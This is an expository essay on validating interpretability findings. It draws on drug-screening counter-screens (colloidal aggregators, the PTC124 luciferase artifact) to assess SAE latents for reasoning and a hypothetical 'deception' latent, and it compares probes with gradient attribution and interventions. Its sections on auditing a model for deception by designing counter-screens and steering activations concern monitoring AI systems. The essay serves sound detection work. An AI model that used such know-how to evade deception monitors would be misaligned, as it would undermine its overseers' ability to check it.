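Uncheckable claims can still be useful leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, well before any obvious cue in the text. The researchers then searched the training data and confirmed the hypothesis when they found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.

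Denamganaï found a case in which an experiment can establish the truth about a model's own processing. The model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and rerunning each question without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could read this from the activation. The explanations generated from the activation never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could tell little about whether it had caused the answer. Two other methods for turning activations into text did no better.

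## Counter-screens for rival explanations

To find out whether latent 731,204 responds to deception or only to accusations, an auditor needs a counter-screen that uses text containing one without the other. According to Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence*, an additional assay qualifies as a counter-screen only if it addresses a specific alternative explanation.

Repeating a measurement under the same conditions tests only whether the result recurs. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors of nsp13* followed up 33 compounds that seemed to block a coronavirus enzyme. Under the original conditions, 27 did so again. In a later test with a little detergent, which exposes a common artifact, only 5 of the 27 kept their potency. Detergent may not account for the whole drop, because that test also replaced the enzyme's DNA substrate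 with RNA and used twenty times as much ATP, which would weaken any compound that competes with ATP to bind the enzyme. A counter-screen is easiest to interpret when it changes only one condition.

Artifacts pass a retest about as often as true hits do, so retesting hardly changes the odds that a hit is real. A good counter-screen passes most true hits and very few artifacts of the kind it targets. Chemists estimate these pass rates by running the counter-screen on known true hits and known artifacts.

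A researcher can remove the suspected cause and check whether the hit remains, or supply the suspected cause without the target and check whether a hit still appears. Chemists have run both tests on the artifact they know best.

### Particles that trap proteins

Shoichet (2006), in *Screening in a spirit haunted world*, recounts how his laboratory came across this artifact by accident while looking for inhibitors of beta-lactamase. The compounds it found also blocked several enzymes that have nothing to do with beta-lactamase. McGovern, Caselli and colleagues (2002), in *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening*, then examined 45 screening hits, 15 from searches against a wide range of targets and 30 from the library of the drug company Pharmacia. They found that 35 of the 45 inhibited several unrelated enzymes. (The Pharmacia compounds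 were weighted towards those that had been hits in many screens, so this is not an estimate of how common the problem is.)

The main clue to the mechanism was that using ten times as much enzyme largely abolished the inhibition. Molecules of the compound had outnumbered molecules of the enzyme by about 10,000 to 1, so the extra enzyme should have made no difference. McGovern and colleagues considered that the compounds might act in clumps, which would be far scarcer than single molecules, so added enzyme could easily overwhelm them. Light scattering and electron microscopy then showed particles 30 to 400 nanometres across, many times the size of the enzymes. A well-behaved inhibitor and an inactive dye, run as controls, formed no particles.

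Chemists call these particles colloidal aggregates and the compounds that form them aggregators. Proteins stick to the particles. When Shoichet's laboratory spun the particles out of solution, the enzyme came down with them. A fluorescent protein mixed with an aggregator gathered into bright dots. In 2006 Shoichet did not know why sticking to a particle stops an enzyme from working, but he doubted that the protein unfolded completely, because the fluorescent one kept glowing. *Promiscuous aggregate-based inhibitors promote enzyme unfolding* reports evidence of partial unfolding. When beta-lactamase was stuck to the particles, stretches covering 41% of its sequence became more exposed to water, and a protein-cutting enzyme broke it down much faster.

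A small amount of non-ionic detergent, such as Triton X-100, breaks up the particles and frees the enzyme, even if the chemist adds it after the reaction has begun. A simple counter-screen is therefore to measure the inhibition with and without detergent. An ordinary inhibitor, which binds the enzyme as a single molecule, should be active both times. If the inhibition vanishes with detergent, the hit was very likely an artifact. The chemist can also test the compound on an unrelated enzyme, so that the suspected cause is present but the target is not.

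In *High-throughput assays for promiscuous inhibitors* (2005), Feng, Shelat and colleagues adapted the detergent test to 96-well plates and set its cutoffs using 19 known aggregators and 27 known non-aggregators. They then tested 298 randomly chosen drug-like molecules. At 30 micromolar, 19% were detergent-sensitive inhibitors, compared with 1.4% at 5 micromolar. Even at the lower rate, false hits would far outnumber true ones in a screen where perhaps one compound in several thousand is a true inhibitor.

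### Where 1,274 hits came from

The most complete account of a hit list comes from a screen of 70,563 compounds against AmpC, the beta-lactamase mentioned earlier. *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) tested every compound at seven or more concentrations and checked whether detergent removed the inhibition. *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) then used mass spectrometry, further counter-screens and crystallography to work out the mechanism of each remaining hit.

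| Explanation of the hit | Compounds | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator: detergent removes the inhibition | 1,204 | 94.5% |
| Beta-lactam that bonds to the enzyme | 25 | 2.0% |
| Reactive compound that bonds to many proteins | 12 | 0.9% |
| Aggregator or irreproducible | 33 | 2.6% |
| Specific, reversible inhibitor | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,274 | 100% |

Beta-lactams are the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin, and AmpC's function is to break them down. The 25 in the table do inhibit the enzyme, so they are true hits for the claim "blocks AmpC". The screen's predictive value was 2% for that claim and zero for "a new kind of reversible inhibitor". The detergent test alone cut the list from 1,274 compounds to 70 and raised the predictive value for "blocks AmpC" to 36%.

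A retest would not have helped much. When the researchers bought fresh samples of 31 compounds from the library and tested them individually, 29 of them, including aggregators, behaved as the screen had classified them.

The zero in the table applies to the screen, not to the whole library. The researchers used docking to choose 16 compounds from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and crystal structures showed them binding as docking had predicted.

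### Errors of the detergent test

Detergent can also weaken a true inhibitor. *Recent Advances in EPAC-Targeted Therapies* explains that greasy compounds may dissolve into clusters of detergent molecules or clump with them, which leaves less of the compound free to bind its target. A chemist who relied on the detergent test alone could discard a true hit.

The remedy is to run the test on a true inhibitor. *Be Aware of Aggregators in the Search for Potential Human ecto-5′-Nucleotidase Inhibitors* did this with ADP, a known specific inhibitor of the enzyme. Adding detergent barely changed the concentration of ADP needed to halve the enzyme's activity, from 29.7 to 31.7 micromolar. For one of the suspect compounds, that concentration rose from 16.3 to more than 100 micromolar.

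*Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors* used different controls in its AmpC test. Rottlerin, a known aggregator, showed that the test could detect aggregation, and the drugs fluconazole and lidocaine showed that it did not flag everything. To count as an aggregator, a compound had to change the enzyme's activity by more than 30 percentage points between the two conditions, with a corrected p-value below 0.05. But a compound that doesn't inhibit the enzyme has no inhibition for detergent to remove, so unlike ADP, it can't show whether a true inhibitor would survive the test.

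Passing a counter-screen rules out only one rival explanation for a compound's activity. *Novel Benzothiazole-Based Ureas as 17β-HSD10 Inhibitors, A Potential Alzheimer's Disease Treatment* therefore paired the detergent test with a test for compounds that react with an assay ingredient to produce hydrogen peroxide, which can also disable an enzyme. None of the compounds appeared to do this, but one looked like an aggregator. The researchers kept it anyway because it belonged to a small series they wanted to follow.

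Whether an effect counts as a rival explanation depends on the claim. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Interference and Artifacts in High-content Screening* lists cell damage among the usual causes of misleading results in image-based tests on cells, but notes that it may be the effect a cancer researcher is looking for.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

The closest counterpart in interpretability is Ma and colleagues' study of latents that seem to represent reasoning. Other researchers had found such latents by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with text in which it does not. But step-by-step reasoning is full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds only to those phrases would also pass the comparison.

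Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all three of these criteria:

- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- **Invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

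The tests covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. Fourteen make up the main experiment, on two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. Six cover older Gemma models and another Llama, and two repeat one configuration with different ranking methods. The reasoning text came from s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems, and from a broader set of general questions. The ordinary text came from a large collection of web pages and other documents.

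For each latent they took its highest activation in each 64-token passage and computed Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates, except in one configuration, where only 78 met the minimum requirements. The candidates' average d was moderate, between 0.60 and 1.04. In the two configurations with different rankings, a candidate's activation was higher on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary one only about two-thirds of the time. Many candidates therefore tracked reasoning poorly even before the counter-screen.

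Next, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. In the simplest versions they placed three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or put them in place of existing words. Other versions inserted two-word or three-word sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without it, and classified each latent by the largest d from any version:

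| Effect of the inserted tokens | Classification |
|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | Token-driven |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | Context-dependent |

In the main configurations, tokens alone activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the full range is 43% to 96%. These percentages also include weak effects. If activations followed a bell curve, an effect size (d) of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the inserted tokens activates a candidate more strongly than one without them only 56% of the time. Large effects appeared in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and in as few as 1% in the smallest Gemma 2 model.

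Each latent had eight chances to respond, one for each version of the insertion, but this should inflate these figures very little. With 500 passages on each side, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero, so luck would rarely produce one that large, even in eight attempts.

The effect of the tokens is easier to judge next to the difference that made the latent a candidate in the first place.

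| Configuration | Mean d, reasoning against ordinary text | Mean d, tokens inserted against not | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, s1K | 0.89 | 1.47 | 66% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 0.85 | 0.91 | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K | 0.84 | 0.54 | 23% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1% | 43% |

In the top row, inserting about three tokens moved the latents more than real reasoning did, which leaves little for a concept of reasoning to explain. In the bottom row, the tokens reproduced about a third of the original difference, so most of it remains unexplained. Both rows support the claim that tokens activate many of the candidates, but only the top row comes close to the AmpC result, where a single artifact accounted for nearly all the hits.

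Ma and colleagues also report a result that works as a counter-screen for genre and subject. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, the top 100 latents from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions shared between 11 and 32 latents, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But most latents appear on only one list, whereas a latent that tracked reasoning itself should appear on both.

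### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent candidates had passed the insertion test, but they could still be responding to longer patterns of style. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini received the latent's strongest tokens, passages that activated it and its activation on every token. It then proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting.
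2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half the maximum seen on the original reasoning passages.
3. It paraphrased five of the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most, with instructions to keep the meaning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
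4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.
5. It weighed all the evidence and decided whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature.

None of the 248 latents analysed in the main configurations met the criteria, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false hits with high confidence. The other configurations added more than a hundred latents, none of which met the criteria either.

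Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One latent that was active on passages working through arithmetic problems, such as 100 − 27, clearly doesn't track reasoning. It was also strongly active on a bland description of a panel discussion, apparently because of nouns like "question", "topic" and "issue", and it stayed inactive on a paraphrase that explained why the subtraction requires borrowing.

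Other counterexamples are doubtful. For a latent that responded to "I need to figure out", one of the supposedly non-reasoning texts describes a person working out which board forms the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Many readers would call that reasoning. In another case, Gemini paraphrased a passage planning an answer about AI ethics as a bare statement that the worst risks arise during data collection. The paraphrase left out the plan, so a latent that tracked planning should have stayed inactive. Since Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and judged the latents, a separate reader who saw the texts without the activations would have been a useful check on which ones involve reasoning.

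Ma and colleagues also steered one model with its top three latents and reported minimal or harmful effects on accuracy. Steering with one of the latents lowered accuracy on a set of difficult four-choice science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. The drop is therefore little evidence about whether the latent represents reasoning.

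### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that may help to explain these results. They suppose that every reasoning passage produces an activation of the form

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a cue that is the same in all reasoning, such as the direction for "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, follows a bell curve in each of k − 1 other directions v₂, …, vₖ, and has an average squared length of 1. All k directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains exactly these directions. The latents' activations zᵢ are whatever values minimise

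‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The penalty causes the same shrinkage as in crosscoders: each coordinate of h loses λ/2, or becomes zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate, so it keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The varied content is spread over k − 1 coordinates with a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), and as k grows, more and more of them fall below λ/2. The theorem bounds what survives of them on average:

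E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose the cue and the varied content are equally strong (a = b = 1) and λ is 0.3. The cue then keeps 72% of its squared strength for any k. The varied content keeps 44% if it is spread over 10 directions, under 5% over 100, and practically nothing over 1,000. A similar bound holds for dictionaries that allow a fixed number of active latents, where the surviving share shrinks roughly as log k / k.

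Here the dictionary contains every necessary direction but still loses most of the varied content. This differs from absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one.

The assumptions are strong, and Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments rather than a description of how SAEs learn. Real reasoning is unlikely to vary randomly and equally in all directions. If it has recurring parts, such as carrying a digit or checking an earlier step, each part could have its own stable direction. The theorem also doesn't depend on v₁ being a word. If a model had one steady internal signal for "working something out", it could take the place of v₁, and the theorem would predict that the dictionary keeps it. The theorem shows that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies. The claim that the constant part is a surface cue is an assumption, and the evidence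 for it has to come from the experiments.

### Whether a true latent would pass

The definition requires a single latent to respond to every kind of reasoning, ignore the phrases that usually accompany reasoning, and still respond however the reasoning is paraphrased. A model might have separate latents for arithmetic, planning and noticing mistakes, and none of them would qualify. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out latents that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents.

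A cue and a process can also be coupled. Writing "First, I need to" may be part of how a model starts to plan, and the same words inserted into a web page may lead it to expect a plan. The latent's response would then reflect a real change in what the model is doing. In a parallel case from drug screening, Shoichet reports that when his laboratory tested more than 50 drugs, seven formed aggregates that inhibited three unrelated enzymes, though only at roughly a thousand times the concentration at which they act on their own targets. One was clotrimazole, an effective antifungal. A failed detergent test means that aggregation explains the hit in that assay, but the compound may still have a specific action elsewhere. Likewise, a latent that responds to inserted tokens may also respond to the underlying process, although the auditor no longer has a reason to think so.

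The search for counterexamples may be too severe. The detergent test applies one fixed condition to every compound, whereas Gemini could adapt its texts to each latent and try again. Suppose a latent responds correctly to 90% of random paraphrases, which would be good by the standards of most dictionaries. Over ten rounds, it would be tested on 50 paraphrases and have an 89% chance of failing at least three, so a thorough search would reject most latents of this quality.

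In practice, the searches rarely took that long. Of the 153 whose length Ma and colleagues report, 75% ended within two rounds, after at most ten paraphrases. A latent that responds to 90% of random paraphrases would miss three or more out of ten only about 7% of the time. The paraphrases were not random, since Gemini wrote them to avoid particular words, but a latent that fails this quickly probably responds to well under 90% of random paraphrases. The objection is stronger for the slower searches, three of which ran to the limit of ten rounds.

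Ma and colleagues report no equivalent of ADP, a latent known to be genuine that goes through the same procedure. Without one, nobody knows the probability s that a genuine latent would pass, and the meaning of zero passes out of 248 depends heavily on s. If a share π of the latents is genuine and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none passes is (1 − πs)²⁴⁸, which drops below 5% once πs exceeds about 1.2%. If genuine latents pass 90% of the time, the result limits the genuine share to about 1.3%. That limit rises to about 12% if they pass 10% of the time, and if they pass 1% of the time, all 248 latents could be genuine.

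The control should be a latent for a property that no word gives away, such as a wrong sum. "7 + 5 = 13" and "7 + 5 = 12" differ by one digit, and either digit can appear in a correct sum. A latent for French text would be a bad control because inserting French words should activate it, so the token test would reject it even if it worked perfectly. If a model's dictionary has a latent that distinguishes wrong sums from right ones on thousands of generated examples, inserted tokens should not activate it, but the paraphrase "seven and five make thirteen" should. If Gemini still found three counterexamples of each kind within two rounds, the procedure would be too severe. If it needed all ten rounds or failed, the 75% of searches that ended quickly would be much stronger evidence. The auditor should also include a known word detector, which the procedure ought to reject at once.

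### Counter-screens for a "deception" latent

An auditor can build similar tests for deception by writing passages that differ only in whether someone lies. Suppose a mechanic either did or did not check a car's brakes, and then tells the customer either that he did or that he didn't. This gives four versions of the story, two honest and two deceptive. If f is the latent's activation while the mechanic speaks, the effect of deception is

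D = ½ [f(did not, says he did) + f(did, says he didn't)] − ½ [f(did, says he did) + f(did not, says he didn't)]

Each word appears equally often on both sides of the subtraction, and so do the topic, the format and the position of the statement. If the latent merely adds a fixed amount for every "not", D is zero. (The auditor should measure f before the encoder's ReLU step, which can make separate contributions look like an interaction.)

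A latent that responds to any contradiction would still get a high D. To test for that, the auditor can add a version in which a colleague skipped the brakes and the mechanic believes the work was done, so his statement contradicts the facts but isn't a lie.

The claim being tested is that latent 731,204 is active when someone in the text deliberately misleads another person, and the table gives tests for five other rival explanations. The table is an illustration, not a published protocol. Before using it, the auditor would need to run the same tests on a latent or probe already known to track a comparable property.

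| Rival explanation | Rival without deception: a true latent stays inactive | Deception without the rival: a true latent stays active |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword, such as "forged" or "alleged" | A blacksmith forged a gate in the alleged birthplace of a poet | A seller hides a car's flood damage, in a passage with no word for lying or fraud |
| Genre, such as crime fiction | A detective story in which every witness tells the truth | A lie in a recipe blog or a laboratory notebook |
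| Topic, such as money | Honest emails about a loan | A child lies about who fed the cat |
| Formatting, such as email headers and quotation marks | The same email thread, with a true statement in place of the false one | The same lie retold as plain prose |
| Position, such as the end of a long passage | A true statement at the same token position | The same lie near the beginning, in a passage of the same length |

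## Orthogonal assays and tests by intervention

A counter-screen only tests rival explanations that somebody has thought of. An auditor who has ruled out keywords, genre, topic, formatting and position may still have missed whatever latent 731,204 responds to. An orthogonal assay can help because it retests the original claim with a method that fails for different reasons. An artifact of the first method will usually fail the second, even if nobody works out what caused it.

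### How much a second method adds

Suppose a hit has passed method A. A pass on method B multiplies the odds that the hit is true by

P(passes B | true, passed A) / P(passes B | false, passed A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The ratio uses B's error rate on false hits that A has already let through, rather than B's error rate on candidates in general.

Let c be the share of those false hits that passed A for a reason that also gets them through B. If B passes the rest at its ordinary false-positive rate α, the denominator is c + (1 − c)α. For a method B that passes 90% of true hits and has an α of 1%, the multiplier falls quickly as c grows:

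| Share of A's false hits with a cause that B shares | Multiplier from passing B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.9 |

In the last row, passing B very slightly lowers the odds that a hit is real. A much cruder method that has a false-positive rate of 10% but shares no causes of failure with A would multiply those odds by 9, more than B does once it shares a tenth of A's artifacts.

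Laboratories don't always use "orthogonal" this strictly. Nowar, Velma and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibition of pathogenic tau signaling via blocking of the phosphatase-activating domain*, screened 17,000 compounds for ones that stop an antibody from attaching to tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease. Their readout, AlphaLISA, uses pairs of beads that give off light when the antibody and tau bring them close together. The assays they call orthogonal replace the antibody or the piece of tau but still use AlphaLISA, so a compound that interferes with the light could pass or fail all of them for the same reason. Nowar and colleagues ran a separate counter-screen for this interference, then used surface plasmon resonance, which detects compounds binding to tau on the surface of a chip and needs no beads. This last step changes the readout, although the tau still comes from the same constructs.

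St John-Campbell and Bhalay (2025), in *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery*, review dozens of ways to detect binding from changes in a protein's stability, structure, optical properties or mass. Each has weaknesses. For example, a fluorescent label can change how a protein binds, and fixing the protein to a surface can change its shape. They recommend comparing binding assays with functional ones, which measure what a compound does. If a compound changes an enzyme's output, a binding assay can confirm that it does so by interacting with the enzyme.

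### PTC124

A nonsense mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell stops making the protein before it is complete. Such mutations cause about 15% of cases of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. PTC Therapeutics looked for a compound that would make cells read through the misplaced signal.

The company tested about 800,000 compounds in two systems, according to *Pharmaceuticals Promoting Premature Termination Codon Readthrough*, a 2023 review. One used human cells carrying a firefly luciferase gene with a stop signal at position 190. The other used a cell-free extract to make protein from luciferase messenger RNA containing a stop signal. In both, a compound that caused readthrough would lead to complete luciferase, which produces light. One artifact passed both tests because both relied on luciferase, although the systems otherwise had little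 in common.

In *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations* (2007), the company's researchers described the compound PTC124, later named ataluren, as selective for premature stop codons and saw broad clinical potential. Two years later, Auld, Thorne and colleagues showed in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression* that PTC124 acts on firefly luciferase itself. It halves the activity of the purified enzyme at only 7 nanomolar.

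PTC124 is one of the luciferase inhibitors that brighten the light by stabilising the enzyme. Cells with the mutated gene still make some complete enzyme, because they occasionally read through a stop codon without help, as the review *Ataluren* explains. *Molecular basis for the high-affinity binding and stabilization of firefly luciferase* (2010) showed why the inhibition doesn't dim the light. Luciferase joins PTC124 to part of an ATP molecule, and the product inhibits the enzyme by binding it extremely tightly. But the reagents used to measure the light contain coenzyme A, which relieves the inhibition, so the accumulated enzyme is active during the measurement.

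In their main test, Auld and colleagues kept the cells and the type of mutation but replaced the firefly reporter with luciferase from the sea pansy *Renilla*, an unrelated enzyme that PTC124 does not inhibit. After 72 hours, PTC124 had raised the firefly signal by about 1,300% but had no effect on the *Renilla* signal. Two antibiotics known to cause readthrough raised both signals, so the *Renilla* assay could detect readthrough. In the reverse test, a compound that inhibits only *Renilla* luciferase raised the signal in the *Renilla* assay, as their explanation predicts.

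Auld and colleagues also compared PTC124 with ten close relatives and two unrelated luciferase inhibitors. Compounds that inhibited the purified enzyme more strongly raised the signal in cells at lower concentrations (r² = 0.85). PTC124 was more than 20 times as potent as the best compounds of its chemical family in a general library. Auld and colleagues attribute this to the company's chemists, who had made thousands of variants and judged them by the firefly signal. The chemists had probably been optimising the artifact without knowing it. An auditor who tuned a steering direction to maximise the score that had first picked it out would run the same risk.

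The company had evidence that did not depend on luciferase. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *New Findings Raise Questions About Process Used to Identify Experimental Drug* (2009) reports that PTC124 increased the amount and function of the affected proteins in cell and animal models of cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Auld and colleagues accepted that the drug might cause readthrough as well as inhibit luciferase. They objected that the assays used to discover it could not have distinguished the two effects.

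Later experiments disagree. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, found no readthrough in a wide range of reporter assays. The company replied that "numerous independent laboratories" had confirmed its results, in a statement quoted in Reverse Rett's *problems plague ptc therapeutics drug ataluren*. In *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor*, an antibiotic restored a mutated hormone receptor to about 20% of normal signalling, while PTC124 restored none at any dose. In support of readthrough, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Ataluren binds to multiple protein synthesis apparatus sites*, used chemical tagging to locate where the drug binds. They found two sites on the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, through which it inhibits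 the normal response to a stop signal. This makes readthrough plausible, but it doesn't show how much occurs in a patient's muscle.

The European Union gave the drug conditional approval for Duchenne in July 2014, under the name Translarna. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Translarna* page, the European Commission declined to renew the approval on 28 March 2025 because nobody had confirmed that the drug works. PTC Therapeutics (2025) noted that individual EU countries could still allow access, and Duchenne UK's *Access to treatments* described the drug as still approved for NHS use after that decision. In the United States, PTC Therapeutics (2026) withdrew its application on 12 February 2026, after the Food and Drug Administration indicated that the data were unlikely to show substantial evidence of effectiveness. In its *March 2026 Update to the Duchenne community* (2026), the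 company said it expected the supply for existing American patients to last about six more months.

These decisions do not settle whether the original hit was false, because a drug can cause some readthrough and still help patients too little for a trial to detect. Inhibiting luciferase does not rule a compound out either. Wilkinson, Reynolds and colleagues found that SMT C1100, another Duchenne candidate that reached Phase II trials, also inhibits it. A compound that inhibits luciferase needs support from other assays, because a firefly signal is no longer evidence for it.

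### Why watching activations is not enough

Most interpretability screens also share a readout, which is a record of activations on text. Average differences, correlations, probe coefficients and even knockoffs are all computed from such records, but the auditor usually wants to know what would happen if she changed an activation. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues worked out how far one can answer that question from such records.

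Let H be a model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ the change that an intervention makes to H. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in H changes. Guo and colleagues call the following average over prompts the attribution:

α = average of Δ · ∇F(H)

It estimates the intervention's effect by assuming the output changes linearly with the activation near its current value. This requires one backward pass through the model per prompt, the same operation used in training.

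Their proof that observation cannot determine α is short. Choose a direction ζ in which the recorded activations never differ, pick one recorded activation H₁, and define a second function:

F*(H) = F(H) + ζ · (H − H₁)

The added term is zero for every recorded activation, so F and F* fit the data equally well and give the same correlations, rankings and probes. But if an intervention shifts the activation by u on average, its effect under F* differs from its effect under F by u · ζ. Scaling or reversing ζ can give the effect any size and either sign.

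How often this matters depends on the data. Guo and colleagues measured effects on groups of at most eleven prompts. Eleven points can differ in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions in which the group's activations varied. Activations from a large and varied collection of text would differ in many more directions, and the theorem would then exclude less. The auditor can also avoid the theorem's limits entirely, since she has the model and can compute its gradients.

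### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

A probe's coefficient implies a prediction, ρ, for an intervention: multiply the coefficient by the change that the intervention makes to the latent's score. Guo and colleagues split its error into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

s = ρ − v · γ

c = (v − u) · γ

e = average of (Δ − u) · (∇F(H) − γ)

Here γ is the average gradient and u is the average change that the intervention makes. The vector v describes how activations as a whole differ between natural prompts whose latent scores differ by as much as the intervention changes the score. The three lines sum to ρ − α for any v, so the formula is true by construction, but researchers can use gradients to estimate each term.

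The first term, s, is the Stein residual, which arises when the output is not a linear function of the score. Suppose the output is 0 on prompts where the score is near 0 and 1 on prompts where it is near 10, with a sudden jump in between. A line through these prompts has a slope of 0.1, but slightly changing the score at either end does not change the output.

The omitted-variable term, c, reflects whatever else changes with the latent in ordinary text. It accounts for the whole error in Guo and colleagues' example of two entries that are always equal, where the probe reads one and the output depends on the other. It also covers tokens that the probe doesn't read. Their probe used only the last token of the prompt, but their ablations changed the latent at every token after the first.

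The last term, e, is the edit-gradient covariance. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but ablation removes whatever activation is present, which varies by prompt. Suppose a latent's activation is 0 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Ablation lowers the output by 0 and by 2, or 1 on average. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, half the true effect. Latents that are rarely active are especially prone to this error. Allowing for the covariance reversed the predicted sign for 26% of the estimates in GPT-2 and 4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

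### The latent ranked first and the latent ranked 23rd

Guo and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using one dictionary per model and tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. They selected latents with FDFI, an observational importance score designed to account for overlap between latents.

In their illustration, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranks latent 102779 first of the 39 latents it selects for the task. Setting that latent to zero changes the probability to 0.353. Setting the latent ranked 23rd to zero raises it to 0.403, although this changes the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely.

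It is easy to read too much into this example. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule required the gradient-based choice to do better. No other case qualified. The 23rd latent raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon by only 1.4 percentage points and the probability of "Italian" for Italy by 0.7. No ablation changed the model's top answer.

The aggregate results are better evidence. Among ablations of single latents that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance mostly because it often makes no prediction. If the latent is inactive on the last token, the predicted change is zero, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. In a fairer comparison, they gave the probes activations averaged over the whole prompt, which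 nearly eliminated the zeros. These probes still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases. On the Gemma models the figure was close to half, so the probe's sign was almost uninformative there.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its sign. Within a task, the gradient predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but at only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

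The gradient is also a local estimate. For very small pushes, the measured effect of steering matched it almost exactly, as it should, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push. Guo and colleagues then checked larger pushes in 28 combinations of model and task, counting how often each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest measured effect per unit of steering:

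| Size of the push | Gradient | FDFI score | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Five standard deviations | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| The latent's highest observed activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice that | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times that | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Random picks would be right in about 3.3 of the 28. At five times the highest activation, which is well within the range people use for steering, the gradient is not much better than that. The observational scores are close to chance at every size.

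The auditor can therefore use the gradient to choose which latents to test, but she has to test them with the real intervention, at the strength her claim is about. She also needs an output to measure. Guo and colleagues had a single correct answer for each prompt, whereas a lie can take many forms. She could compare the log-probabilities of a true and a false reply written in advance, but she would learn only about those two replies.

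### How interventions mislead

Interventions avoid the problems of observation but have their own, such as pushing activations outside the range seen in training. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next computation. If an activation has length 100 and steering adds a push of length 300 at right angles to it, the sum has a length of about 316. After rescaling, the original activation has less than a third of its former strength. The model may therefore stop lying simply because it can no longer process the conversation properly.

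Ablation can also put a model in a state it doesn't normally reach. Zero is an unusual value for a latent that is active on nearly every token, so some researchers replace the activation with its average instead. Even a common value can be unusual in context, such as zero for a "fraud" latent in the middle of a story about fraud.

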